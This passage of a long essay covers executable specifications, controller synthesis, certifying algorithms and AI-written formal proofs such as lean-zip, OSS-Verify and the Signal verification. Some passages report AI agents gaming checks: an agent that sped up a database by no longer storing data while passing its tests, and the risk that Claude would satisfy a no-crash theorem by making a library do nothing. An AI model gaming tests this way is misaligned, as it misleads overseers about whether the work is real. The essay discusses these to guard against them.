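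No program can test the second line of the specification. Somebody could run all the short programs, but some would still be running after a year, and any of those might later stop and print something larger. Deciding whether a program will ever stop is the halting problem, which no program solves in general.

For any fixed n, some program prints B(n), since it could simply contain the number. But it can't be much shorter than n characters, or adding 1 to its output would lead to the same contradiction. A program that prints B(1,000,000) therefore needs almost a million characters, while the specification fits into a few hundred, depending on how long the definition of the programming language is. Each further zero in n adds one character to the specification and makes the shortest program about ten times as long, so the length ratio here has no limit.

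### Should a specification be able to run?

In *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* (1989), the paper that Fuchs was answering, Ian Hayes and Cliff Jones used such cases to argue against requiring specifications to be executable. They wanted a language that could express any problem, including the halting problem, and thought this requirement would prevent it. They also feared that programmers would copy the structure of an executable specification even where another was better, and that such a specification would allow only one result where several were acceptable. They considered running a specification on examples a much weaker check than proving general properties of it.

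Fuchs answered the worry about several acceptable results well. In a logic language, where a program is a set of conditions and the computer searches for values that meet them, the sorting specification returned both permissible orders of two records with equal keys. Fuchs's answer about problems that no program can solve is less complete. Hayes and Jones had specified the infinite sequence of Hamming numbers, whose only prime factors are 2, 3 and 5. No program can finish printing an infinite sequence, so Fuchs had the program list the Hamming numbers up to a limit, such as 20. Where no suitable limit is known, Fuchs proposed an "educated guess", but a search with a guessed limit can stop before it reaches the answer. Setting a limit would not help with the halting problem.

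Another of their examples specifies an approximate square root of x as a program result within 0.01 of some real number r whose square is x. Fuchs objects that nobody could use this even to test a proposed answer, because it does not indicate how to find r. But a little algebra makes it possible to test an answer without finding r. To test 1.41 as the root of 2, it is enough to confirm that 1.40² is below 2 and 1.42² is above it. Turning a specification into a test can therefore take some thought.

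Fuchs cared most about mistakes in the specification. No formal method can prove that a specification matches what its users want, so people have to inspect it, reason about it and try it out. If the specification is executable, they can try it before anyone writes the real program. Fuchs conceded that making it executable does little to help prove that program correct. The TiCoder study has since strengthened the case for trying things out.

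Hehner thought the whole debate was misplaced. In his view, the first specification should be as clear as possible, and whether all or part of it can run is secondary. That seems right for the examples above. The definition of the greatest common divisor is equally clear with and without Fuchs's limit, and the version with the limit can also be tried on small numbers.

### Controllers, and what counts as their size

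The best-known theorem about short specifications and large implementations concerns controllers, such as the circuit that decides which part of a computer may use the memory next. A controller runs indefinitely and must respond to each input before the next one arrives. Engineers specify it in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "next" and "eventually". An example specification, from Kupferman and Vardi's *Synthesis of Trigger Properties*, is that whenever an acknowledgement immediately follows a request, a grant must eventually come.

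Some specifications of this kind are consistent but impossible to implement. *Synthesis of Designs* (Pnueli, 2006) gives an example in which the controller would have to know future requests to decide whether to give a grant.

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 how to construct a controller automatically from a specification in linear temporal logic whenever one exists. Their method can take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2ⁿ) for a specification of length n. This is 256 for n = 3, more than 4 billion for n = 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ for n = 10. Some of that time is unavoidable because the controller itself can be that large. Kupferman and Vardi credit Rosner with showing that for some temporal specifications, though not typical ones, every program that meets them is at least doubly exponentially larger than the specification.

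A related family of formulas shows where numbers of this size come from. A machine reads a series of words, each consisting of n letters, all a or b. It then reads a dollar sign and one last word, and must decide whether that word has occurred before. The formula is short because it only has to state that some earlier word matches the last one at each of the n positions. Any word could come last, so the machine must store the whole set of words it has read. There are 2ⁿ possible words and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets.

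Pnueli traces the two exponentials to two steps in the construction. The first turns the formula into an automaton that can guess, in this case which of the earlier words will match. The second turns that automaton into one that never guesses and must track all the possibilities at once.

Even experts make mistakes in formulas like these. Orna Kupferman and Adin Rosenberg published two families of them, and Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) had to correct both before adding them to Spot, a software library for temporal logic. The first formula is only six lines long. Some of the errors were obvious misprints, but a verifier would have used the formulas exactly as printed.

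The theorem is weaker evidence about program length than it appears, because "size" here means the number of states, the different conditions the controller can be in. Fearnley, Peled and Schewe (2012), in *Synthesis of Succinct Systems*, point out that a binary counter with n digits has 2ⁿ states, although a program for it is tiny. The same is true of the machine that remembers words:

```
seen = empty set
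for each word w before the dollar sign: add w to seen
read the last word w
answer whether w is in seen
```

These four lines work for every n, so the program does not grow with n. The set can take up one bit of memory for each possible word, which is 128 bytes for n = 10 and 137 gigabytes for n = 40. An exponential amount of memory is therefore enough to represent the doubly exponential number of states.

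Fearnley and colleagues asked whether a controller can always be small, meaning that its program and memory are both bounded by a polynomial in the length of the specification. For a related notation, computation tree logic, they showed that small controllers always exist if and only if PSPACE equals EXPTIME, which would mean that every problem solvable in exponential time is also solvable with polynomial memory. In 2012 most theorists believed that the two classes differ, so some specifications probably do need large controllers. But proving that a particular family of specifications needs them would also prove that the classes differ, which people expected to be extremely hard. Fearnley and colleagues took this as a sign that specifications arising in practice may well have small controllers.

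If memory and time do not matter, the program can always be short. After each input, it tries the possible outputs one by one and chooses one after which it can still satisfy the rest of the specification. The program consists of the specification plus a general search routine, so it again works by listing candidates and testing them. Fearnley and colleagues build their small controllers this way, and they need the assumption that PSPACE equals EXPTIME only to keep the memory small.

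The problem is harder when several processes must cooperate. Pnueli and Rosner proved that no program can decide in general whether a suitable set of processes exists. Namjoshi, Thakkar and Trefler note that one can still list the candidates and check each with a standard tool, and that this search will find a solution if there is one but may otherwise run forever. Even a single process with 10 states has around 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of transitions between its states.

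### When the program is shorter

A complete specification can be much longer than a program that meets it, because the specification has to cover every acceptable output and the program only has to produce one. Suppose the acceptable outputs are 0 and every whole number from 1 to 999,999 for which a coin toss lands heads. The program "return 0" is correct and has eight characters, but a complete specification almost always takes about a million bits, or 125,000 characters, because there are far more possible sets of outputs than short descriptions.

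This is consistent with the argument that a program can serve as a specification. "The output equals 0" is short, but it rejects all the other numbers on the list, so it is a complete specification only if each input has a single right output. A client who is happy with 0 can specify 0, but needs the full list once there is a further condition, such as that the output must be above 500. Real requirements, such as those for laying out text in lines, can also be longer than a program that meets them.

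A program can be shorter than its specification and still be harder to write. A post on the blog Surfing Complexity, *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024), specifies a program that solves the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. If the program only has to report whether the conjecture is true, either "return true" or "return false" is a correct one-line program, but nobody knew which when the post appeared. Hayes and Jones had used Fermat's last theorem in the same way in 1989. Andrew Wiles proved that theorem a few years later, so anybody can now write the program for it.

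### Answers that come with a certificate

Someone who receives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8051 can check them without knowing how the program found them or who wrote it. This practical advantage of factoring does not depend on program length, and many other problems seem at first to lack it. If a program reports that 97 is the greatest common divisor of 8051 and 8633, it is easy to confirm that 97 divides both. But the specification also requires that no larger number does, and Fuchs's version tests this by trying the larger numbers.

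A certifying algorithm solves this by returning some extra information, the certificate, that makes the answer easy to check. Here the certificate consists of the numbers 14 and −15, because

```
14 * 8633 - 15 * 8051 = 97
```

Any number that divides both 8633 and 8051 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 97 and cannot be larger than 97. Checking the equation takes two multiplications and a subtraction, so there is no need to search for a larger common divisor. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, with a little extra bookkeeping, also produces the two multipliers in the equation.

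Certificates can also show that something is impossible. Suppose a program has to seat guests at two tables so that no enemies share a table. If it finds a seating plan, the plan is easy to check. If no such plan exists, it can return an odd number of guests arranged in a ring, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which is impossible when their number is odd. Not every problem has known short certificates for both answers.

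Certificates save a lot of work when nobody trusts the author of the code. The user needs only a checker, which is often a few lines long, and a proof that every answer it accepts satisfies the specification. Otherwise, somebody has to prove the whole program correct or accept the risk that it isn't. The program that finds the answers can be large and badly written, and its author can change it without anyone repeating the proof.

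As with any runtime check, the user gives up the guarantee that the program is correct on all inputs. A checker cannot make the program produce a right answer, or any answer by a deadline. It also does not restrict what else the program does while it runs, so the code still has to run where it can do no harm.

Mathematicians now rely on this arrangement on a very large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, some with Lean-checked proofs, and hardly any human had yet understood any of them (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Lean's kernel checks all those lines, so nobody has to read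 them.

Someone still has to read the formal statement of the theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about mistakes in translating a theorem into it, because Lean would then certify a different theorem from the one people intended.

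## Compression software written and proved by AI agents

Compressed data are easy to check because anyone can decompress them and compare the result with the original. The lean-zip project proved that this check succeeds for all inputs up to a certain size. In February 2026, Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean. zlib is a C library for lossless compression that many programs include.

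According to De Moura, Claude first wrote a plain, readable version of zlib in Lean, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and proved theorems about it. Claude then began a faster version, which it was to prove equivalent to the plain one.

Accounts differ on how many agents took part. The verification researcher Kiran Gopinathan, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, credits ten, while de Moura wrote of a single agent. The figure of ten may come from another project, because de Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, says ten agents built a small programming language called Radix. CC (2026), in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software*, counts about 660 Claude Code sessions on lean-zip and 653 merged changes between 19 February and 22 April.

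### The theorem

Apart from Lean's notation, the main theorem is:

```
requires: size(data) < 1024 * 1024 * 1024
ensures:  decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
```

Compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte (here 1,073,741,824 bytes) returns the original. The `level` sets how much work the compressor does to shrink the data, and the theorem holds for every level. The "ok" means decompression ends without an error.

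The round-trip specification is shorter than the specification of sorting, which needs a definition of "count". It only has to name the two programs and require that compressing and then decompressing an input returns the same input. It doesn't define what compressed data look like.

The proof is much longer than the code. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) puts the proof at 32,000 lines and says the whole conversion took about a week. Nayuki's *Simple DEFLATE decompressor*, a Java program for the compression method zlib uses, has fewer than 1,000 lines. If lean-zip's decompressor is close to that length, the ratio of proof to code is in the hundreds, well above the figure for TimSort.

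The limit of one gigabyte has nothing to do with compression. Lean normally demands a proof that a function will finish, and a cheap way to provide one is to give the function a counter, known as fuel, that falls with each step and stops the function at zero. The limit ensures that the fuel lasts. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have got rid of it. By June, slides from Lean (2026) showed a version in which the caller sets the limit:

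```
requires: size(data) <= maxOutputSize
ensures:  decompress(compress(data, level), maxOutputSize) = ok(data)
```

This precondition corresponds to something users want, because a program that opens files from strangers needs a way to stop early. An attacker can make a tiny file that expands until it fills the computer's memory.

People leave out or misstate the precondition when they describe the theorem, even though it is half of the statement. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) told a University of Minnesota audience in March that the AI had proved the code correct "for every possible input", when the theorem still had a one-gigabyte limit. CC prints the newer form, in which the caller sets the limit, but explains it as covering every input under one gigabyte. Neither mistake does much harm, but they show that even people who know Lean can misdescribe a two-line specification.

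### What a round trip leaves open

These two programs satisfy the theorem:

```
compress(data, level) = data
decompress(data)      = ok(data)
```

They do nothing at all, and the proof would take about one line instead of 32,000.

A specification that requires a correct round trip cannot also require the output to be shorter than the input, because no program could meet both requirements. Decompression can recover every file only if each one compresses to a different output. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file, so at least one file of every length fails to shrink.

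Users want typical files to get much smaller, but nobody has a formal definition of "typical". Users also differ in how long they are willing to wait. Korinsky (2026), in *Hellishly Slow Level 13 DEFLATE Compression*, added a setting to an existing compressor that saves a further 0.134% on a standard set of files and takes 56 times as long. The setting is worth using only for a file that one person compresses and a great many people download.

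A more serious gap is that the theorem doesn't guarantee compatibility with other programs. zlib uses a method called DEFLATE, which replaces repeated text with references to earlier text, then gives frequent symbols shorter codes than rare ones. For example, it could store "banana banana" as "banana" and a space, followed by an instruction to go back seven characters and copy six. Suppose lean-zip's compressor always wrote a distance one too large, and its decompressor always went back one character less than instructed. The two mistakes would cancel out and the theorem would still hold, but no other program could read the files correctly.

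The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself. Gopinathan's description of decompression as "exactly the inverse of compression" is true in only one direction, because other programs may encode the same text with different references and codes. Most files a decompressor receives come from other programs, and a few come from attackers. A decompressor could reject all of these files and still satisfy the theorem.

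lean-zip covers some of this separately. Claude also proved round trips for raw DEFLATE and for the gzip format, and Gopinathan reports that the proofs extend to the codes for frequent symbols and to a checksum that detects damaged files. In de Moura's account, conformity with the published format rests on the readable implementation and the zlib tests it passed. De Moura writes that these tests confirmed that the two libraries behave the same, which is more than a finite number of tests can do. Size and speed are left to benchmarks.

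In an older project, Senjak (2018) translated the DEFLATE standard itself into the language of Coq (now Rocq). Senjak also proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, the first such proof for DEFLATE that Senjak knew of. Checking the programs against a formal standard would reveal mistakes in the compressor and decompressor that cancel each other out, unless the translation contained them too. Senjak could only test the translation, not prove it correct, because the original standard is in English. The programs also had problems with memory and running time.

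Proving a few properties of a format is not enough for compatibility either. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format, that lean-zip inspired. It works through a table of states. Each state stands for a symbol and leads to one of a range of next states, depending on the bits that follow. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the program that builds the table:

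- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the number of states that its frequency calls for.
- No state leads outside the table.
- For every symbol that occurs and every target state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads to the target.

A fast decompressor depends on all four. But all four would still be true if the program swapped two states of the same symbol, and the decompressor would then misread files made by other compressors. The blog's author used the three sample tables in the published standard as ordinary tests, which should catch such a swap.

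Users also have to call the functions that the theorem covers. In *lean-zip*, an early README that Morrison published as kim-em describes the package as Lean bindings for the C libraries, so Lean passes the work to C code. Its examples call `Zlib.compress`, but the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`. This matters because the C code still has memory errors. The release notes in zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* list one function that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer.

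### Trying to break it 105.8 million times

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. Gopinathan spent a weekend in April 2026 having Claude fuzz lean-zip, after removing the theorems, the documentation and the C bindings. Only Lean code remained, so Claude could not know that the code came with proofs. Gopinathan feared that knowing this would make Claude give up early.

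Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They tested six parts of the library: extraction of ZIP, tar and tar.gz archives, decompression of gzip and raw DEFLATE, and compression. Starting from 359 sample files, they ran the code 105,823,818 times, roughly 1,500 times a second. Claude also built versions of the program that report memory errors and undefined behaviour, ran tools that search code for suspicious patterns, and wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

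Four inputs crashed the program. None of the crashes came from the compression and decompression code that the proofs cover, and Claude found no memory errors there. Claude still had no information about the proofs when it described the code as one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

The round-trip theorem explains little of the study's result, because it does not cover malformed files. Lean itself rules out most memory errors, since when a program reads an array element, either the programmer has proved that the element exists or the program checks while it runs. The study is also weak evidence about the theorem, because fuzzers that look for crashes and memory errors would be unlikely to detect a file that decompressed to the wrong text.

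### Two faults outside the proofs

A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. lean-zip's archive reader tried to reserve that much memory without checking the number. Gopinathan describes a 156-byte archive containing a file with a recorded size of several exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). lean-zip ran out of memory and crashed when it read this archive, so anyone who could send it a file could shut it down. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the archive.

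This fault is a case of missing specification. Nobody had stated or proved anything about the archive reader. One line would have been enough:

```
ensures: no read asks for more bytes than the archive contains
```

A round-trip theorem for archives would not have helped, because an archive that lean-zip had made correctly would never record a false size.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for its own records. A 64-bit computer counts up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then starts again at zero. If an archive gave that number as a file's size, the sum was 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stored as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. Such an overflow can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory.

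Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this fault. The release notes for version 4.29.1 date the repair to 14 April (Lean, 2026). The runtime now checks the addition and reports an out-of-memory error if the check fails.

The runtime is part of the trusted base, so no proof about lean-zip could have revealed the overflow. But both faults depend on an archive with a false size, and a reader that met the one-line specification above would have rejected that archive before requesting memory from the runtime, so this attack would not have reached the overflow. Gopinathan compares the outcome with an earlier study of the verified compiler CompCert, which also found bugs only outside the verified part.

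De Moura's advice to Lorica about trusting only the kernel applies to the theorem, but anyone who runs lean-zip also relies on Lean's compiler and runtime. The kernel has needed repairs too. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two postmortems about soundness bugs, which can allow a kernel to accept a false proof. Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them in Lean, under close supervision, and proved it consistent. A Rust translation of that kernel guards against errors in Lean's compiler and runtime, since Rust's are unlikely to have the same error. A user can have all the kernels check lean-zip's proof, but that would not have prevented the overflow, which happened while the program was running.

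### Rewriting the code for speed

Once the theorem exists, agents can change the program without anyone reviewing the new code. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes how this worked for lean-zip. An agent tries an optimisation, and Lean checks the theorem again. If the old proof no longer works for the new code, the agent must repair the proof or abandon the change. A benchmark then shows whether the program is faster.

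In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a library written in Rust took 5.77 seconds. But lean-zip used more memory, and other highly optimised libraries were still faster. ImperialViolet's Zstandard decompressor, which nobody had optimised in this way, was ten times slower than the standard tool.

Optimising for speed makes any gap in the specification more dangerous. Lorica mentions an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. The fastest compressor that satisfies the round-trip theorem returns its input unchanged, so a benchmark has to measure output size as well as time.

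The format needs protection too. The names `compress` and `decompress` in the theorem refer to whatever code the agents wrote last. If the agents change both programs, they can change the file format without changing a word of the theorem. The way to prevent this is to keep the plain decompressor fixed and prove two statements about the fast programs:

```
ensures: plain_decompress(fast_compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
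ensures: fast_decompress(file) = plain_decompress(file)   for every file
```

(The first still needs a limit on the size of the data.) The plain decompressor now defines the format. The fast compressor may use any references and codes that the plain program can read, and the fast decompressor must treat files from other programs, including malformed ones, exactly as the plain one does. De Moura's fourth step, proving the fast version equivalent to the readable one, goes in this direction. But this approach makes the specification much longer. Someone has to compare the whole plain decompressor with the published standard, which, judging by Nayuki's program, means reading hundreds of lines instead of two.

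For some tasks, a very short, plain program specifies every detail of the output. FizzBuzz is a children's counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3, "Buzz" replaces multiples of 5, and "FizzBuzz" replaces multiples of both. The rule takes five lines of Lean. Programmers have competed for years to print the sequence as fast as possible, and in December 2026 Gopinathan reported in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* that agents had beaten the human record. The agents wrote 1,053 lines of assembly code, the symbolic form of a processor's own instructions, and proved that every byte the program prints is correct. Its slowest run produced 334 gigabytes a second. The human record of 224 was set on an older processor, but Gopinathan says the new program also beats the fastest run of a human-written program on the same machine.

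Here an agent can't gain speed by printing something else, because only one output is acceptable. The proof is also about the assembly code itself, so it doesn't depend on the Lean runtime. But it does depend on the agents' own model of the processor and Linux, and an error in that model could leave the program wrong even though the theorem is true.

Cryptography suits this method well because published standards already define the output exactly. zkSecurity, the company behind *zk.golf*, wrote by hand a Lean specification of SHA-256, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints, and asked language models for circuits that provably meet it. It has since opened a public competition for the most efficient circuits. Verified Garbage (2026) is a cryptography library that language models wrote in assembly code. Each of its programs must give the correct output and must also be proved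 to run in constant time, which means that its timing doesn't depend on secret data. Otherwise an attacker could work out a key by measuring how long the program takes. The library runs on six families of processors, and its developers had to specify the instructions of each.

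## Specifications that are partial or reused: 123 libraries, Signal and a translation project

lean-zip was new code, written with a proof in mind. Most software in use is older, much of it is in C, and hardly any of it has a formal specification. In October 2026 Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that Claude had nevertheless proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody wrote specifications for them by hand. The two companies generated the specifications from tests that the libraries' developers already had. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the motive: AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software, so the standard defences are no longer enough.

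### From a test to a theorem

All 123 libraries use OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each library has at least one fuzz harness, a short program that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library. A harness for an XML library might pass the bytes to the parser and discard the result. The harness contains no expected output, because the fuzzer checks only for crashes.

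A fuzzer tries as many inputs as time allows. The new project, called OSS-Verify, covers every input up to a size limit. As Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe it, the theorem for each harness amounts to this:

```
requires: size(input) < 64 MB
ensures:  the harness ends normally, with no memory error
          and no failed assertion
```

This has to hold however the operating system responds and wherever it places the program's data in memory. An assertion is a check that a programmer has put into the code. Some harnesses compress the input, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original, so for those libraries the theorem includes a round trip like lean-zip's.

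To produce the theorem, OSS-Verify first compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple set of instructions. A C program that reads past the end of an array often keeps running, so the compiler inserts checks that turn such errors into crashes. The theorem does not cover errors that these checks miss. OSS-Verify then combines the compiled program with a mathematical model of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement that this program never crashes. Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

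If the library has a bug, no proof exists. Claude then repairs the library and proves a new theorem that OSS-Verify generates for the repaired version. Claude could cheat at this step, since the simplest way to stop a library from crashing is to make it do nothing. OSS-Verify therefore penalises patches, gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logs every patch for an audit. If the specification were complete, the proof would rule out patches that cheat in this way.

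Lim and colleagues count 239 harnesses and put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the same figure for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. OpenNET puts the total at 180 million lines, as does Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), whereas Keles wrote of a billion. The lower figure is more plausible, since 239 proofs of 600,000 lines would come to 143 million. Nobody has to read the proofs, and a harness can be shorter than ten lines.

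Trying to prove these theorems revealed hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and others were logic errors.

The results apply only to programs that run as a single thread and contain all their libraries, rather than loading some at run time. They also assume that the hardware works as designed. The 64 MB limit is less serious because OSS-Verify can regenerate the theorem with a higher limit, though Claude would then have to repeat the proof.

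### What a harness leaves out

A fuzz harness usually calls a few of a library's functions in a fixed order. The proof covers only that order, while other programs may call the same functions differently. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading a stream of bytes. A program opens the stream, reads from it in pieces and closes it. The function that reads is, slightly simplified:

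```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos >= h.cap: return 0
    if len > h.cap: len = h.cap
    copy len bytes, starting at h.pos, into buffer
    h.pos = h.pos + len
    return len
```

Here h.cap is the length of the stream and h.pos is the position reached so far. The third line is wrong because it limits len to the length of the whole stream instead of the bytes that remain, h.cap − h.pos. Suppose the stream has 64 bytes and a program makes two 40-byte reads. The second starts at position 40 and copies 40 bytes, although only 24 remain, so it reads 16 bytes past the end.

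The harness for this library opens a stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read h.pos is 0, so the two limits are the same and nothing goes wrong. The theorem therefore holds for every input, but the library still has a memory error that any well-behaved program could trigger.

Lim and colleagues made this library up, but they also examined real ones. For 29 of the libraries with published proofs, they measured what share of the functions available to other programs appear in the harness. The average was 22.1%, with 58% for zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads JSON data. These percentages probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because a single call to a parser can run most of a library. But even a harness that calls every function may call them in only one order.

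As a replacement, Lim and colleagues propose what they call a verification harness. It treats the input bytes as a list of instructions, each of which selects a function to call and an argument. Since the theorem covers all inputs, it then covers all sequences of calls, including two reads in a row. But some sequences are the caller's fault. Nobody expects a library to survive a program that reads from a stream it has already closed. The harness has to skip such calls, and somebody has to work out which ones they are. For the example there are five rules:

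- Read only from an open stream.
- Have only one stream open at a time, and close only an open one.
- Use a stream only if the attempt to open it succeeded.
- Never use a stream after closing it.
- Never ask for more bytes than the buffer can hold.

These are preconditions, and for real libraries they are scattered across the code and documentation. Lim and colleagues had agents collect them, write the ordering rules in temporal logic and build the harnesses, which people then reviewed. The agents found 234 ordering rules in the 29 libraries. One library needed 33, and two needed none because their functions keep no information between calls. The new harnesses call 89.3% of the available functions on average, and the team found some new bugs when it used them for ordinary fuzzing.

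The better specification is also longer. In the example, the library has 19 lines, the fuzz harness 9 and the verification harness about 50, including comments. Harnesses for real libraries, which have up to 145,000 lines, are shorter relative to the code, and Lim and colleagues describe theirs as short and easy to review. But they left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two cryptography libraries with more than 2,000 available functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness that covered them all. The length of such a specification depends more on how many ways a library offers to use its code than on how much code it contains.

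Lim and colleagues published the theorems for the new harnesses as a challenge, and nobody has yet proved them. They are harder to prove because a program can make any number of calls, and each call starts from whatever state the previous ones left behind. The proof needs an invariant that holds between calls. In the example, the invariant is that h.pos never exceeds h.cap, which the faulty line fails to ensure.

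Even a proof for every sequence of calls would establish only that the library doesn't crash. A JSON parser that read 12 as 21 would pass. It is easy to state that a program does not crash, because the statement is the same for every program, whereas somebody has to specify the correct output of each function separately. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a project to verify a library of about 34,000 functions. A tool generated 16,748 harnesses for them, and a verifier showed that 11,970 were free of the kinds of undefined behaviour it can detect. Only 989 functions have been through the stricter test of a proof against their own precondition and postcondition.

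Anthropic and Theorem went further in one case. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code never crashes, but it requires a formal version of the standard.

### Proving the compiled program

Most of the proofs in earlier sections are about source code. They apply to the compiled program only if the compiler is correct and the verifier interprets the language the same way the compiler does.

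*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) is about cryptographic code in Rust that two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate into Lean. According to the paper, anyone who relies on its theorems has to trust both tools, the Rust compiler, and the parts of the compiler that produce instructions for each kind of processor. The project also doesn't prove that the code's timing keeps secret data hidden. The developers of Verified Garbage could prove this for their code because they worked with assembly.

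OSS-Verify starts from the compiled program, so the proof would have to account for mistakes made by the compiler like any other fault. Keles also sees an advantage in needing only one model of the processor for every language, since compiled programs all consist of the same machine instructions. Working from source code would require a separate mathematical model for each language, and languages such as C have complicated rules.

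In exchange, as with the FizzBuzz program in assembly code, the model of the processor and the operating system becomes part of the trusted base. Keles therefore considers proofs about compiled programs only a small part of the solution. Such models do contain mistakes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about the bytes of the compiled kernel of xv6, a small operating system. The work found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the standard RISC-V model that the proof relied on, and one in the software that translates this model into Lean.

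The theorem covers only the program compiled for RISC-V. Most computers have other processors, so their users run a different translation of the same source code. Anyone who takes the theorem as evidence about that translation is trusting a compiler again. The alternative is to model the more common processors. In October the security company Zellic published a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. Leip acknowledges that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026).

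### Signal: properties that belong to one protocol

"Does not crash" means the same for every program, but "keeps messages secret" does not. When Google DeepMind set out to verify the messenger Signal, people therefore had to decide what to prove about that protocol in particular. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, announced the result on 10 November. It concerns libsignal, the library that implements the protocol, and covers four properties:

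- Handshake secrecy: when two people start a conversation, nobody else learns the key they agree on.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from Alice really does.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot decrypt earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once both sides have exchanged fresh keys.

Each takes one line in English and much more in a formal language. Forward secrecy, for example, depends on the fact that Signal uses a new key for each message and deletes it afterwards. In outline, the statement is:

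```
requires: Alice and Bob have deleted the key for message m
          before the attacker steals their remaining keys
ensures:  the attacker cannot learn m from the stolen keys
          and the recorded traffic
```

The precondition matters because a thief can steal the key to a message that is still on its way. The end of the postcondition matters too, because phones normally keep old messages in readable form, and a thief who unlocks the phone can read them there. To make the statement precise, its author has to define what the attacker can see and do, when a theft happens and which keys exist at that moment, and none of these definitions would help specify an XML parser.

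An agent drafted the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs by themselves, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long, although the summary of the company's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code.

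One per cent is still a lot to read, because the trusted specifications and the processor model together come to about 26,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. Other projects can reuse the processor model, which describes the ARM chips found in most phones, but the definitions of secrecy and authentication are useful only for Signal and similar protocols.

The proofs also rest on assumptions about cryptography, which differ between symbolic and computational proofs. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. They can rule out mistakes in how the protocol combines its parts, but they do not apply if somebody breaks the encryption method. Computational proofs allow the attacker to try any calculation that is feasible in practice. They show that an attacker who could break the protocol could also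 solve a mathematical problem that people believe is too hard. As with factoring, that belief is usually unproven.

The proof covers unmodified libsignal code, but only part of it. Google DeepMind compiled a harness, as OSS-Verify did. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that this test program sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. The proof therefore doesn't cover group conversations or the app that displays the messages. The theorems would still hold if the app sent a copy of every message to somebody else.

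A specification this long can easily contain a mistake that makes it too weak. Google DeepMind tested for this by putting two old bugs that Signal had fixed long ago back into a separate copy of the code. Schock writes that in both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is useful evidence, because a specification that any program satisfies would not have exposed either bug. But two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

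### A translation project with one rule

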